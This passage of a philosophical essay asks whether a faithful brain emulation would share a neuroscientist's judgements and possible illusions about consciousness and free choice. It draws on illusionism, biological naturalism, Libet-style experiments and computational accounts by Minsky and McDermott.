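Balog raises a stronger objection when she asks how we could represent phenomenal properties at all if nothing has ever had them. We can trace how people came to talk about ghosts, and we can build the idea of a unicorn out of horses and horns, but our idea of how pain feels does not seem to be built from simpler ones. Frankish suggests that such concepts might get their meaning from their role in thought, or that they might combine an ability to recognise a certain brain state with a mistaken general theory about it, as when a gullible guest at a séance refers to "that kind of ectoplasm". Balog calls the appeal to roles "little more than hand-waving", and Frankish does sketch these possibilities without working either one out.

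If Balog is right, strong illusionism about consciousness is false, but this has fewer implications for the neuroscientist's choice of lunch. Balog limits her claim to experiences that a person is currently attending to, and she accepts that there are reasonable doubts about, for example, how well people know their own motives. The neuroscientist's judgement that the salad was still possible can be false however the choosing felt. A realist about consciousness can therefore accept that the copy misrepresents its choice just as the neuroscientist does, and leave open whether it also has the feeling that accompanies her error.

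### Why people resist illusionism

People who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines soon accept that their eyes mislead them. Very few accept that introspection misleads them about consciousness, and many find the suggestion insane. In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer argues that illusionists have to explain this difference, a task he calls the illusion meta-problem.

Confidence alone does not explain the resistance. Kammerer points out that he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating his two hands, though he is extremely sure he has them. But he cannot clearly imagine that it seems to him, from the inside, that he is experiencing red when he is not. Some introspective mistakes are easier to imagine. Suppose fraternity members blindfold a newcomer, tell him that a razor is about to cut his throat, and touch him with an icicle. He judges that he is in pain, then realises that he only feels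 cold. We can understand this as a hasty judgement, but it is much harder to suppose that everything appeared to him exactly as if he were in pain when he was not.

In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer suggests where the difficulty comes from. He thinks people have an innate theory of mind, which works automatically and which they can neither inspect nor revise. They use it to understand other people and also to introspect. Their concept of an experience of red combines the ability to recognise red with a general concept of experience, which this theory supplies. He summarises the core of the theory in four principles:

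1. Things can appear to a person, either correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear to her because she is in an inner state that she undergoes and does not actively produce. Such a state is an experience.
3. A thing appears to her when, out of all the inner states she could be in, she is in the one that most resembles it.
4. We classify an experience by what it makes appear, so an experience of a rose is one that makes a rose appear.

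A woman called Julie can be in the inner state that most resembles the presence of a red rose even when there is no rose, so people easily understand an illusion of a rose. Now suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose. By the third principle, she must be in the inner state that most resembles that experience. Nothing resembles an experience more than the experience itself, so it can appear to her that she is having the experience only if she is. By the same reasoning, whenever she has the experience, it appears to her that she does.

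Anyone who thinks with these principles will find the claim that experience is an illusion contradictory, even if it is true. Kammerer avoids the contradiction by using a different concept of appearance, in which "it appears to me that p" means only that I have a momentary disposition to believe p, which contrary information does not remove. Experience can then appear to exist without existing, so the claim is coherent, though still very hard to believe.

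Kammerer presents this as an account of how the resistance could arise, and he offers no experimental evidence for it. The account depends most on the third principle, which he supports mainly by noting that philosophers since Aristotle and Epicurus have thought that experiences resemble what they present. Balog could accept all his claims about our naive theory and reply that the theory is right on this point.

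The theory would be part of how a brain is organised, whether or not it is right, so a faithful copy would have it too. The copy would find it as hard as we do to take seriously the idea that it has no experiences, even if it has none. Its resistance would then be no evidence that it is conscious, and ours may be poor evidence that we are.

Kammerer restricts his account to perceptual experience. Extending it to choice suggests that people should find illusions of free will easier to contemplate, because a person makes a decision rather than merely undergoing it. That seems correct. Many people reject the idea that a choice could seem open without being open, but few of them have trouble understanding it.

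### Simulated storms

Some critics reject the second premise, that functional organisation determines what a state represents. Searle objected that a simulated storm does not make the computer wet, so we should not expect a simulated brain to produce a mind. In his Chinese Room argument, he also held that a system can follow formal rules for handling symbols without understanding them. If he is right, nothing in the copy represents a choice as open, and the programmers merely interpret some of its numbers that way.

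Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reply that simulations preserve some things and lose others. A program that models a storm keeps the mathematical relations but not the water, so it isn't wet. But a program that models a pocket calculator really adds two and two. A simulation reproduces something if that thing depends only on the pattern of its operations, and not on its material. Searle's comparison therefore assumes that minds are like storms, though the reply doesn't show that they are like calculators.

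The calculator seems the better comparison for the copy's judgement, since a representation of an open choice functions by guiding thought and speech. Searle could answer that a calculator adds only for the people who read its display. Kanai and Ma (2026) try to meet this objection in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They hold that a system has a given computational structure only if the states in that structure affect what the system does, including what it would do if someone interfered with it, so a convenient interpretation is not enough.

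They illustrate the requirement with a small machine. It has two internal variables, x and y, and receives an input u, all of which are either 0 or 1. At each step the variables change as follows:

x(t+1) = y(t),  y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t).

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The machine's output is x. An engineer could copy the machine by building a second one with two registers that follow the same rules, or by making a lookup table that lists the correct output for every possible series of inputs. Both copies would give the same outputs for the same inputs. But if she sets y to 1 in the two-register copy, its later behaviour changes just as the original's would. She can't make the same change to the table, because no part of it corresponds to y.

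Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of internal causal structure, any system with the same structure has the same conscious properties, even if people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they do not claim that an ordinary digital computer running a brain model would meet the conditions. Their account gives good reason to distinguish a faithful copy from a table of the neuroscientist's likely remarks, but it does not fully answer Searle, who could accept that the copy's states have all the right effects and still ask what makes them about anything.

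### Content and history

Some philosophers think that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system or in its past. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to carry on with his work. Davidson argued that it doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them.

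Ruth Millikan's and Fred Dretske's theories lead to similar conclusions. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive. In roughly the same way, an inner state represents something because evolution or learning gave it, or the mechanism that produces it, the job of doing so. It misrepresents when it fails at that job. On these theories, a newly formed Swampman's states can't misrepresent anything, because it has no evolutionary or personal past to give them jobs. It therefore can't have any of Davidson's illusions, even though it has his functional organisation.

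The natural reply is that an emulation, unlike a swamp creature, would be copied from someone with the usual evolutionary and personal past. Engineers would copy the neuroscientist's brain states because of what those states did in her. Millikan's theory in particular allows functions to pass from one thing to another through copying. Similarly, a misprint is still a misprint when the book is reprinted, but scratches on a rock that happen to have the same shape are not misprints. If this reply is right, the copy inherits her history and therefore the content of her judgements.

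This is a good reply for emulations made by scanning people, but it has limits. If a computer produced the same program by chance, the program would behave just like the scanned copy but would be in Swampman's position. A strict follower of Millikan or Dretske could also argue that the engineers gave the copied states a new job, such as reproducing the neuroscientist's conversation, and that a state that does this job misrepresents nothing. Some contents might also change over time. If the copy spends years in a virtual town, its word "soup" may come to refer to virtual soup.

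The copy's judgements about its own choices seem less exposed to this last problem, because the choosing they describe happens inside the copy. Frankish prefers a theory on which roles inside the head determine the content of our concepts of experience. If that is right, neither history nor surroundings would matter. He needs a theory of this kind anyway, because he holds that phenomenal properties have never existed. If a concept got its content only from causal contact with the thing it refers to, nobody, original or copy, could have a concept of phenomenal properties.

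### Biological naturalism

Other critics can accept that the copy makes the same judgements and still deny that it feels anything. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth (2025) challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on its current course, but more plausible if systems become more like brains or living things.

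One of Seth's points concerns metabolism, the chemistry by which cells obtain energy and maintain themselves. According to the introduction to *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Alex O'Connor's interview with him, some neurons interact directly with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. This is a serious practical difficulty for emulation. But if metabolism affects what the neuroscientist thinks and says, a faithful copy already includes a model of it by definition. The philosophical claim therefore has to be that modelling metabolism is not enough, because nothing in the computer is keeping itself alive.

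That claim could be true, but it needs a reason why life should matter for feeling. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth examines might not be unique to living systems. Kanai and Ma ask biological naturalists to identify what living material does that matters for consciousness. If another medium could do the same thing, the difference in material would not settle whether it was conscious. A biological naturalist might reasonably answer that nobody has shown that organisation is sufficient for consciousness either.

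Seth is also open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive", as the critical commentary *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes. An emulation running on hardware that repaired and sustained itself might qualify, while the same emulation in an ordinary data centre presumably would not, even though both would make identical judgements about themselves.

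### Fading and dancing qualia

In the 1990s, Chalmers devised two thought experiments to show that qualia, or phenomenal properties, would survive a change of material as long as the functional organisation stayed the same.

Suppose surgeons replace the neuroscientist's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that receive and send the same signals. She behaves normally throughout. If the resulting silicon brain feels nothing, her experience must have disappeared during the replacement. If it had vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe.

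Otherwise her experience faded gradually. Halfway through, she looks at a bowl of bright red tomato soup, experiences a dull pink, and says sincerely that the soup is a brilliant red. She isn't ill and she reasons as well as ever, yet she is wrong about nearly everything she is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that her experience did not fade at all.

The dancing version is directed against people who think silicon would have different feelings, rather than none. Suppose a silicon copy of part of her visual system would produce an experience of blue where her neurons produce red. The surgeons install the copy next to the original and add a switch that determines which of them is connected to the rest of her brain. As they flip it back and forth, her experience of the soup changes from red to blue and back. But the two circuits have the same functional organisation, so her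 behaviour and reasoning can't change, and she never remarks on it. Chalmers thinks it absurd that an attentive person could miss such large changes. He concludes that, by the laws of nature in our world, systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences.

Neither thought experiment is decisive. Both depend on the assumption that a clear-headed person could not be badly wrong about what she is experiencing, and a biological naturalist has grounds to reject it in these cases. The surgeons have preserved everything that produces her judgements, so she would call the soup bright red whether or not her experience had faded. Her failure to notice any fading is therefore no evidence that her experience is intact. Chalmers can answer that this leaves her mind strangely disconnected from her experience, but replacing all of a person's neurons with silicon may have strange effects.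 Illusionists won't accept the assumption either, because they already think that healthy people are thoroughly mistaken about their experience.

Seth's point about metabolism also applies to the surgery. If a replacement part has to reproduce a neuron's metabolism to respond as the neuron would, the surgeons may end up building something close to a living cell, and the experiment would then show little about silicon. Even if every step is possible, the finished brain still has a separate physical part for each neuron, unlike an emulation on an ordinary computer. Chalmers's argument therefore needs a further stage, in which the parts gradually move into a single machine, as in the story of Twin Tononi. That stage relies on the same assumption about noticing.

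The thought experiments do show that separating feeling from organisation has a price. Anyone who does so has to accept that a person could lose her feelings, or have them change completely, without ever being in a position to realise it. Some realists find this unacceptable and conclude that a faithful copy would feel what the original feels, while biological naturalists can accept it. These are the consequences for a faithful copy, assuming that it inherits the content of its original's states:

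| View | Same reports? | Same judgements? | Same felt appearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusionists | Yes | Yes, including the mistaken judgement that it has phenomenal properties | There is none in either. Both represent themselves as having it |
| Functionalist realists | Yes | Yes | Yes. A choice that felt open to the original feels open to the copy |
| Biological naturalists | Yes | Yes in their effects, though any part that consists of experience is missing | No, unless the copy is in some relevant sense alive |

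## The experience of free will and how far it is mistaken

The copy can inherit the neuroscientist's illusion about choice only if she has one. She thinks she does, but "free will" covers several impressions, and some could be wrong while others are right. When she orders the soup, it seems to her that she is the one choosing, that her conscious decision starts the act, that she could have the salad instead, and that nothing beforehand has settled what she will choose.

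| Part of the experience | How it seems at lunch | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | She produces the order herself | Something other than her own wants, beliefs and reasoning produced it |
| Conscious initiation | Her conscious decision starts her saying "soup" | The act was already under way before she consciously decided, or her decision made no difference to it |
| Open alternatives | She could order the salad | She could not have had the salad even if she had wanted it |
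| Independence from prior causes | Nothing beforehand has settled what she will pick | Everything up to the moment of choice, together with the laws of nature, left only one possible outcome |

Only the last row concerns determinism, the view that the state of the world at one moment and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. The other impressions could be mistaken even if determinism is false. For example, if the kitchen has run out of salad and the waiter hasn't told her, she is wrong to think she can have it, whether or not determinism is true.

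Philosophers disagree about how to interpret some of these rows. Timothy O'Connor reports that he seems to produce his decisions himself, in view of his reasons, and that the reasons do not seem to cause them. If that is what authorship means, the neuroscientist's experience would be false when her wants and beliefs caused her decision. Others reply that her wants and beliefs are part of her, so a decision they cause is hers.

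It is also unclear how much of this is experience rather than judgement. Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, uses "agentive experiences" for the phenomenal states that accompany one's own actions. Deery and Nahmias (2023) note in *The Experience of Free Agency* that some philosophers think these supposed experiences are judgements people form to explain their own behaviour. Whether or not those philosophers are right, a copy of a brain would share the judgements.

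### What people say it is like

Philosophers have usually relied on introspection to describe the experience of choice, and their descriptions conflict. Searle finds that ordinary action comes with a sense that we could be doing something else with "all other conditions remaining the same". John Stuart Mill found that he could imagine himself choosing to commit a murder only by supposing that something before the choice had been different, namely that he had wanted the murder more than he dreaded it.

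Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, suspected that each side in the free will debate had let its theory influence its introspection. They therefore asked 96 students who had not yet studied free will to imagine or remember a tough decision, and to say what they would mean by "I could have chosen otherwise". Of these, 62% meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35% meant that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and the rest chose neither.

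They also looked for reports from people who had not been prompted with a theory. Twelve people thought aloud while choosing between three apartments, and mostly mentioned features they liked or disliked. In a study from 1927, Honoria Wells and five other trained observers tasted liquids, chose between them in pairs, and described each choice immediately. Their early descriptions were rather passive. One observer wrote that a liquid "seemed to draw me". After being told to attend closely to what their reports left out, the observers began to find an experience of "Self-activity". It is unclear whether they had learned to notice something real or only what to say.

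Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, got the opposite result from the student survey. They first asked people whether it felt as if they could take either of two options, such as steering an imaginary sled left or right, giving a real 50 cents to one of two charities, or pressing one of two buttons, one of which paid a small bonus. They then explained determinism to everyone who had felt able to do either. If determinism is true, they said, replaying the entire past would make Mount St Helens erupt again and make Barack Obama pick Joe Biden again. People who twice failed a question about this did not continue.

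The remaining participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that determinism would make the feeling mistaken, or would mean that they couldn't really have chosen differently. Five groups judged a present or imagined choice, and a sixth judged a statement about a past one. Their averages ranged from 4.93 to 5.85, all above the midpoint of 4. A seventh group considered the feeling of not knowing which button paid the bonus and averaged only 2.66, so people did not simply think determinism conflicts with everything.

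Deery and colleagues think that the 2004 survey went wrong by asking about difficult past decisions. When Martin Luther said he could do no other, he may have been expressing his commitment, while still feeling that the choice was up to him. Their own study also has a weakness. Participants had just read that, under determinism, Obama's decision "had to happen", so they may not have needed introspection to say that they "couldn't really have chosen differently". The researchers point out that the sled question avoided this wording and still gave the same result, though its two averages were the lowest of the six.

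Deery and Nahmias, who led the opposing studies, later wrote together that the limited evidence is mixed. Nearly everyone in the 2013 study reported open alternatives, including 31 of 33 people in the sled scenario. It is still uncertain whether people also experience their choices as independent of prior causes, or only conclude that they must be when asked.

### Why compatibilists think the experience may be accurate

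Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Libertarians about free will hold that we have it and that it requires determinism to be false. If the experience of choosing includes a sense of independence from prior causes, then in a deterministic world people are under an illusion for much of their waking lives, a conclusion most compatibilists would like to avoid.

Some compatibilists explain what "could have" means. Kadri Vihvelin treats an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. The neuroscientist can order the salad because she would order it if she chose to, as long as her body kept working and nothing interfered. Determinism doesn't remove that disposition any more than it makes glass unbreakable. A libertarian will object that the neuroscientist wanted to know whether she could have *chosen* the salad. Mill answers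 that she would have chosen it if she had wanted it more, which is true but may not be what she feels.

On J. J. C. Smart's more modest reading, someone who says that a fallen plate could have broken means only that, for all anyone knew at the time, it was going to break. A diner who says "I could have the salad" might likewise mean that she doesn't yet know what she will order. The button study counts against the idea that people ordinarily mean this, because its participants treated ignorance and the ability to choose very differently.

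Terry Horgan accepts that people tend to describe their experience as libertarian, but thinks they misdescribe it. Compare two claims:

- My experience does not present my choice as determined by my prior states.
- My experience presents my choice as *not* determined by my prior states.

Introspection can establish the weaker claim, but people go on to infer the stronger one. In Kammerer's terms, this would be a sparse illusion. If Horgan is right, the neuroscientist's experience of choosing is accurate but incomplete, and she makes her mistake when she interprets it. Deery and colleagues reply that people's judgements are at least some evidence of what they experience, and that making a judgement often enough may change the experience.

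Oisín Deery has also argued that an experience with libertarian content could be accurate in a deterministic world, an idea he borrows from Chalmers's work on colour. An apple looks as if a simple red quality were spread over its surface, and probably nothing has that quality. Yet we still distinguish seeing a red apple from hallucinating one. Chalmers concludes that colour experience also has a less demanding standard of accuracy, which the apple meets if it has whatever property normally causes such experiences. By the same standard, Deery says, the experience of choosing is accurate if the choice has whatever property normally underlies the feeling of being free. In *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, Horgan and Timmons (2022) make a similar comparison with colour.

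The comparison is helpful, but Frankish picks out quasi-phenomenal redness in much the same way, by what it normally causes, and still counts the resulting representation as an illusion. So a compatibilist and an illusionist could agree on everything that happens in the neuroscientist's brain and on how it represents her choice, but disagree about whether to call that representation mistaken.

### When the conscious intention comes

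A few experiments bear on conscious initiation more directly than any survey. The most famous used the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in voltage that scalp electrodes can record before a person moves at a time they choose. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested whether people become aware of intending to move as early as this drift begins.

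Their results came from five students, who watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. The students flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. Because a single readiness potential is hard to pick out, the researchers averaged the brain recordings from each series of 40 movements.

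In 20 series in which students said they had planned none of the movements, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students placed their wish to move only 192 milliseconds before that activity. The potential therefore preceded the wish by about a third of a second, and by about 0.8 seconds in series with some planning. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously, though they thought a person might still have time to veto it.

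The reported times are the less reliable of the two measurements. The students placed their awareness of *moving* 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, which is odd if they were reporting something that had happened. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* reports that the time people give for an intention also depends on how the experimenters set up the clock. In two later sets of experiments, participants placed their intention clearly earlier than their awareness of moving only if they had already done a round of reporting the movement. Those who started by reporting their intention gave about the same times for both. Perhaps participants learned from the earlier round that an intention should come first, and worked out its time accordingly.

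Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, pooled 43 studies with 804 participants. Only six of the studies measured the gap between brain activity and reported intention. In those six, the brain activity preceded the reported intention by 479 milliseconds on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 344 to 614. They would expect the true gap in a new study of the same kind to be between 116 and 842 milliseconds, so the brain activity would still come first at the low end. But six studies are little evidence for decades of argument about free will, and Braun and colleagues call some of the original findings more fragile than people had assumed.

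What the early brain activity *is* matters more than the exact gap. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that most of it is not preparation for a movement at all. They modelled the decision about when to move as a quantity x that changes in small steps of time Δt:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))Δt + c·ξ·√Δt.

Here I is a weak, steady push that comes from the person having agreed to move at some point, and k is a leak that pulls x back down. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at every step and c sets the size of the noise. x fluctuates around I/k, somewhat below the threshold for movement, and the person moves when the noise carries x over that threshold.

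If an experimenter lines up many of these movements and averages x over the time before each one, the average will climb slowly towards the movement. This happens because runs in which x did not climb produced no movement, so they are left out of the average. Someone who averaged a share price over the days before each record high would also see a steady rise, even if the price moved at random.

The team tested the model's prediction that participants would respond quickly to a click if x happened to be high when it came. They interrupted participants with clicks at unpredictable moments and told them to press a button as fast as they could. The quickest responses did follow a slow drift that had begun well before the click, when participants could not have been preparing to respond to it.

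On this account, the decision comes when x crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and perhaps close to when people report their intention. The early part of the readiness potential is therefore not a sign that the brain has already decided, which removes Libet's main reason for thinking that the act begins without the person. But this does not show that the conscious intention begins the act, since the fluctuations that largely determine when the person moves are themselves unconscious. Researchers still disagree about the potential, and according to Braun and colleagues, some interpret it as a specific cause of voluntary action.

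Even on Libet's interpretation, an earlier cause would not prevent a later decision from also being a cause. The neuroscientist's hunger began before she decided on soup, but her decision may still have made her order it. The participants had also consciously decided, before recording began, to move when they felt like it. *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) describes the later process as configured by these conditional intentions and concludes that such tasks do not seriously challenge our intuition of free will.

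Flexing a wrist is probably not much like choosing lunch, let alone a career. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices between charities with choices in which $1,000 was at stake. They found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but hardly any before the consequential ones.

### Mistakes about who acted

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer, rather than perceive, that their will caused an action, and that they do so when a suitable thought comes just before the action and no other cause is obvious. He and Thalia Wheatley tested this in their 1999 "I Spy" study.

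A participant and a second person secretly working for the experimenters rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of many small objects and stopped it about every 30 seconds. After each stop, the participant rated how much she had intended it. She also heard words through headphones, some of which named objects in the picture. On some trials, the second person forced the cursor to stop at an object, and the participant heard its name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

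Participants gave these forced stops higher ratings when the word came one or five seconds beforehand than when it came much earlier or too late. Having the right thought at the right time apparently made them feel more responsible for stops they had not caused. This was a real error about authorship, but a limited one, because the ratings stayed around the middle of the scale and the experimenters had made it unusually hard to tell who was moving the cursor.

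Wegner drew the larger conclusion that conscious will is an illusion. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, takes him to mean that one brain system produces our actions while a separate one produces the experience of willing them, and finds the evidence for this inconclusive. Tampering with a car's wires can make the fuel gauge read full, but that doesn't show that the gauge is usually wrong or the tank usually empty. Carruthers (2007), in *The illusion of conscious will*, also rejects many of Wegner's arguments. He finds more promise in the one that starts from how constantly people interpret themselves, but says it has a gap if slow, deliberate reasoning works differently from fast, automatic thought.

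In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues showed that an intention to move and a movement can each occur without the other. They electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed that they had moved, although electrodes on the muscles recorded no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' limbs or mouths move, but they firmly denied having moved.

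The brain can represent an act as intended, and even as done, when there was no act, and it can produce an act without the person's knowledge. People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated also make false claims of authorship, and people with certain disorders disown movements they made. These cases suggest that the feeling of acting depends on particular processes, which can fail. They don't show that a conscious intention has no effect when those processes are working. The seven surgical patients were also a small and unusual group, and nobody asked them to weigh reasons.

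### What the copy would inherit

Imagine that the neuroscientist and her copy have both just ordered soup.

The copy's belief that it made a choice itself is ordinarily true, as is the same belief in the woman who was scanned, because the choice came from its own preferences and comparison of the options. The copy would also inherit her capacity for error. In a suitable version of the *I Spy* study, a well-timed word should raise its ratings of how far it intended an action, as it would raise hers. The copy's memory of choosing yesterday's lunch, before the scan, is accurate about how the choice was made, but whether the copy made it depends on one's theory of personal identity. If authorship means that a self produces the decision and its wants and beliefs do not, then anyone who thinks that wants and beliefs cause decisions will say that both the copy and the woman are mistaken.

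Whether the neuroscientist's conscious decision started her act is disputed. Libet's timings once looked like good evidence that it did not. Schurger's model has made that evidence much weaker, but provides no evidence that the decision did start the act. For the copy, the answer also depends on what "conscious" means. If it means available for reasoning and report, there is as much reason to think the copy's decision started its act as there is to think hers did. If it means felt, and the biological naturalists are right that the copy feels nothing, then the copy is wrong that a conscious decision started its act, even if she is right about hers.

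On a compatibilist reading, the woman and her copy are both right that they could have had the salad, provided it was available. The copy's rule for changing state matches the brain's rule for every state the brain could be in, including those in which she wants salad more than soup. If she would have ordered the salad in that case, so would the copy. The copy's belief is therefore true for the same reason as hers, and it would remain true even if both systems were fully deterministic.

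Independence from prior causes is the part of free will most likely to be an illusion, and also the part that people may not experience at all. None of these experiments tests it. Libet measured when a process began, and an undetermined process can begin early. The random numbers in Schurger's model stand for fluctuations that could be fully caused. In 2008 a team led by John-Dylan Haynes used brain scans to predict, several seconds ahead, which of two buttons people would press. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, which is possible whether or not the brain is deterministic. *I Spy* and the surgical studies concern who or what caused an act, but not whether that cause left any other outcome possible.

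If the neuroscientist represents her choice as undetermined and her brain is deterministic, she and her copy have the same illusion. If the processes that produce her choice are not deterministic, the copy could be mistaken where she is right. Engineers would probably replace the brain's noise with pseudo-random numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value. If the copy is run repeatedly with the same starting value, initial state and menu, it will order the soup every time, and each time it will judge that nothing had determined its choice. Engineers could remove this difference by using a physical source of randomness, but a libertarian would still ask whether a choice that depended on a random event was up to the neuroscientist or her copy.

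## Why a deterministic program could take its own choices to be open

A copy of the neuroscientist that orders soup on every identical run would still judge each time that its choice had not been determined in advance, because she judges her own choices that way. But if her brain is also deterministic, why would she judge them that way?

Since the 1960s, several people working in computing and AI have tried to explain why a deterministic system would represent its own choices as open. They start from tasks the system has to perform, such as describing itself, planning and predicting. Their explanations mainly concern two parts of the experience of free will, the sense of having open alternatives and the sense of choosing independently of prior causes. If any of these explanations is right, a person could be convinced that her choices are undetermined even if her brain is deterministic, and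 an emulation of her brain would be convinced for the same reason.

### A will with nothing in it

One of the earliest explanations comes from *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky counts one thing as a model of another if somebody can use the first to answer questions about the second. The neuroscientist answers questions about the world using a model of it in her brain, and that model includes a simpler model of herself. She can use this self-model to answer a question about her height. To answer a question about how her mind works, she has to describe the self-model, and for that she needs a further model of the self-model.

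She knows rules for some areas of this description, such as that she gets irritable when she is hungry and that she avoids cream, but she knows of none for other areas. She could suppose that chance operates there, but Minsky thinks people find control by chance as humiliating as control by laws. So they add a third area, a will or conscious agent that works neither by rule nor by chance.

This area stays empty because people reclassify whatever they learn about it. Suppose a colleague points out that the neuroscientist always orders soup when it rains. She had thought of those lunches as free choices, but once she accepts the pattern, she counts it as a habit. She would do the same with any other regularity, so there is never anything definite to say about the will. That would explain why people insist that a free choice differs from a random one but can't say how.

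Minsky conjectures that people add a will, rather than leave the area blank, because as children they learn to recognise when others are forcing them to do things, and to dislike it. When they later hear that laws control their behaviour, they class the laws with other kinds of force and resent them too. He offers no evidence for this, but his explanation depends on it or something like it. Without the resentment, a person who found no rule behind her choice of soup might say that she didn't know why she chose it.

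A scan of the neuroscientist's brain would capture the lasting effects of her childhood, so her copy would have both the resentment and the habit of attributing regularities in her choices to something other than her will. If the engineers let the copy read a log of its own activity, it might have far more information about itself than she has. But nobody could add a record of billions of simulated neurons to a self-model as a rule, so most of the copy's choices would remain as mysterious to it as hers are to her.

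Minsky also expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn as people in their convictions about free will, consciousness, and mind and matter. He thought the strength of such a conviction, in a person or a machine, is evidence only about the self-model behind it. His prediction is safer for a copied brain than for a machine designed from scratch, which might not mind being subject to laws.

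### The robot and the bomb

Drew McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Mind and Mechanism*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on resentment. He imagines a robot that predicts events by running a model of its surroundings. The model contains a symbol, R, that stands for the robot itself. The robot is standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse, and the following happens:

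1. The model predicts that the bomb will explode. The robot has no plans to move, so the model also predicts that R will be destroyed.
2. The robot has a standing order to replace its plans whenever the model predicts damage to R.
3. It tries out other actions in the model and finds that R survives if R rolls out of the room.
4. It rolls out of the room.

An outside observer could see that each step causes the next. But the robot can't predict R's behaviour as it predicts the bomb's, because its own predicting is one of the causes of what R does. If it tried to simulate R on a faster processor, the simulation would reach the point at which R looks for a faster processor on which to simulate R. If it read R's program instead, it would eventually come to the instruction to read R's program. It can conclude only that R will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it leaves.

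That conclusion is enough for the robot to act on. McDermott infers that a sensible designer, or evolution, would mark R as exempt from causal laws whenever the system is working out what R will do next. He claims that any system that models its own behaviour, uses the model to choose, and has beliefs about its own decisions will believe those decisions are undetermined. In his view, to have free will is simply to make decisions with a model that contains this exemption. He admits many people will find this disappointing, but thinks any other kind of free will is unlikely to exist.

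McDermott goes too far when he calls a complete self-model incoherent. Minsky had already pointed out that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, can print a full description of itself and use it in its calculations. But a machine can't analyse every step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first one.

A self-model also doesn't have to be complete to be right. Stenberg (2005), in *Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind*, imagines that the robot uses a simplified robot, R0, as its self-model. R0 notices the bomb and leaves, but unlike the real robot, it doesn't model another robot, so it isn't quite accurate. The next model, R1, contains a model of R0, R2 contains a model of R1, and so on. None of them is perfect, but they all leave the room, so the robot can correctly predict that it will leave too.

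Stenberg then argues that this method fails in Newcomb's problem. The robot can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the robot would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both. R0 takes both boxes, because together they always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. R1 predicts that R0 will find the opaque box empty, so it takes only the opaque box. R2 predicts R1's choice, infers that the million is there, and takes both. The models alternate like this forever, so the robot never reaches a stable prediction of its own choice. Stenberg concludes that a system like this will regard at least some of its decisions as undetermined, which is a weaker claim than McDermott's that it will regard all of them that way.

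Choosing lunch is rarely like Newcomb's problem, so Stenberg's repair alone would not explain much about the neuroscientist. But a planner has reason to keep its next act open even when the act is easy to predict. Suppose the robot predicted that it would leave and recorded this in its model as a fact. It could no longer work out what would happen if it stayed, so it would lose the comparison that gives it a reason to leave. If it had instead recorded that it would stay, it would never have looked for a way out. So it has to treat both options as open while it compares them, even if another part of the system has already predicted which one it will choose.

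A planner can treat an act as open while believing that the act has a cause, just as a family can budget for several possible rents without believing that landlords set rents for no reason. McDermott allows that the robot might believe everything it does is caused. This weakens his claim about what the robot must believe, but makes his account a better explanation of why the impression of freedom persists. The neuroscientist has to treat soup and salad as open options each time she reads a menu, whatever she believes about free will. McDermott reports that accepting his theory hasn't changed how he thinks about his actions.

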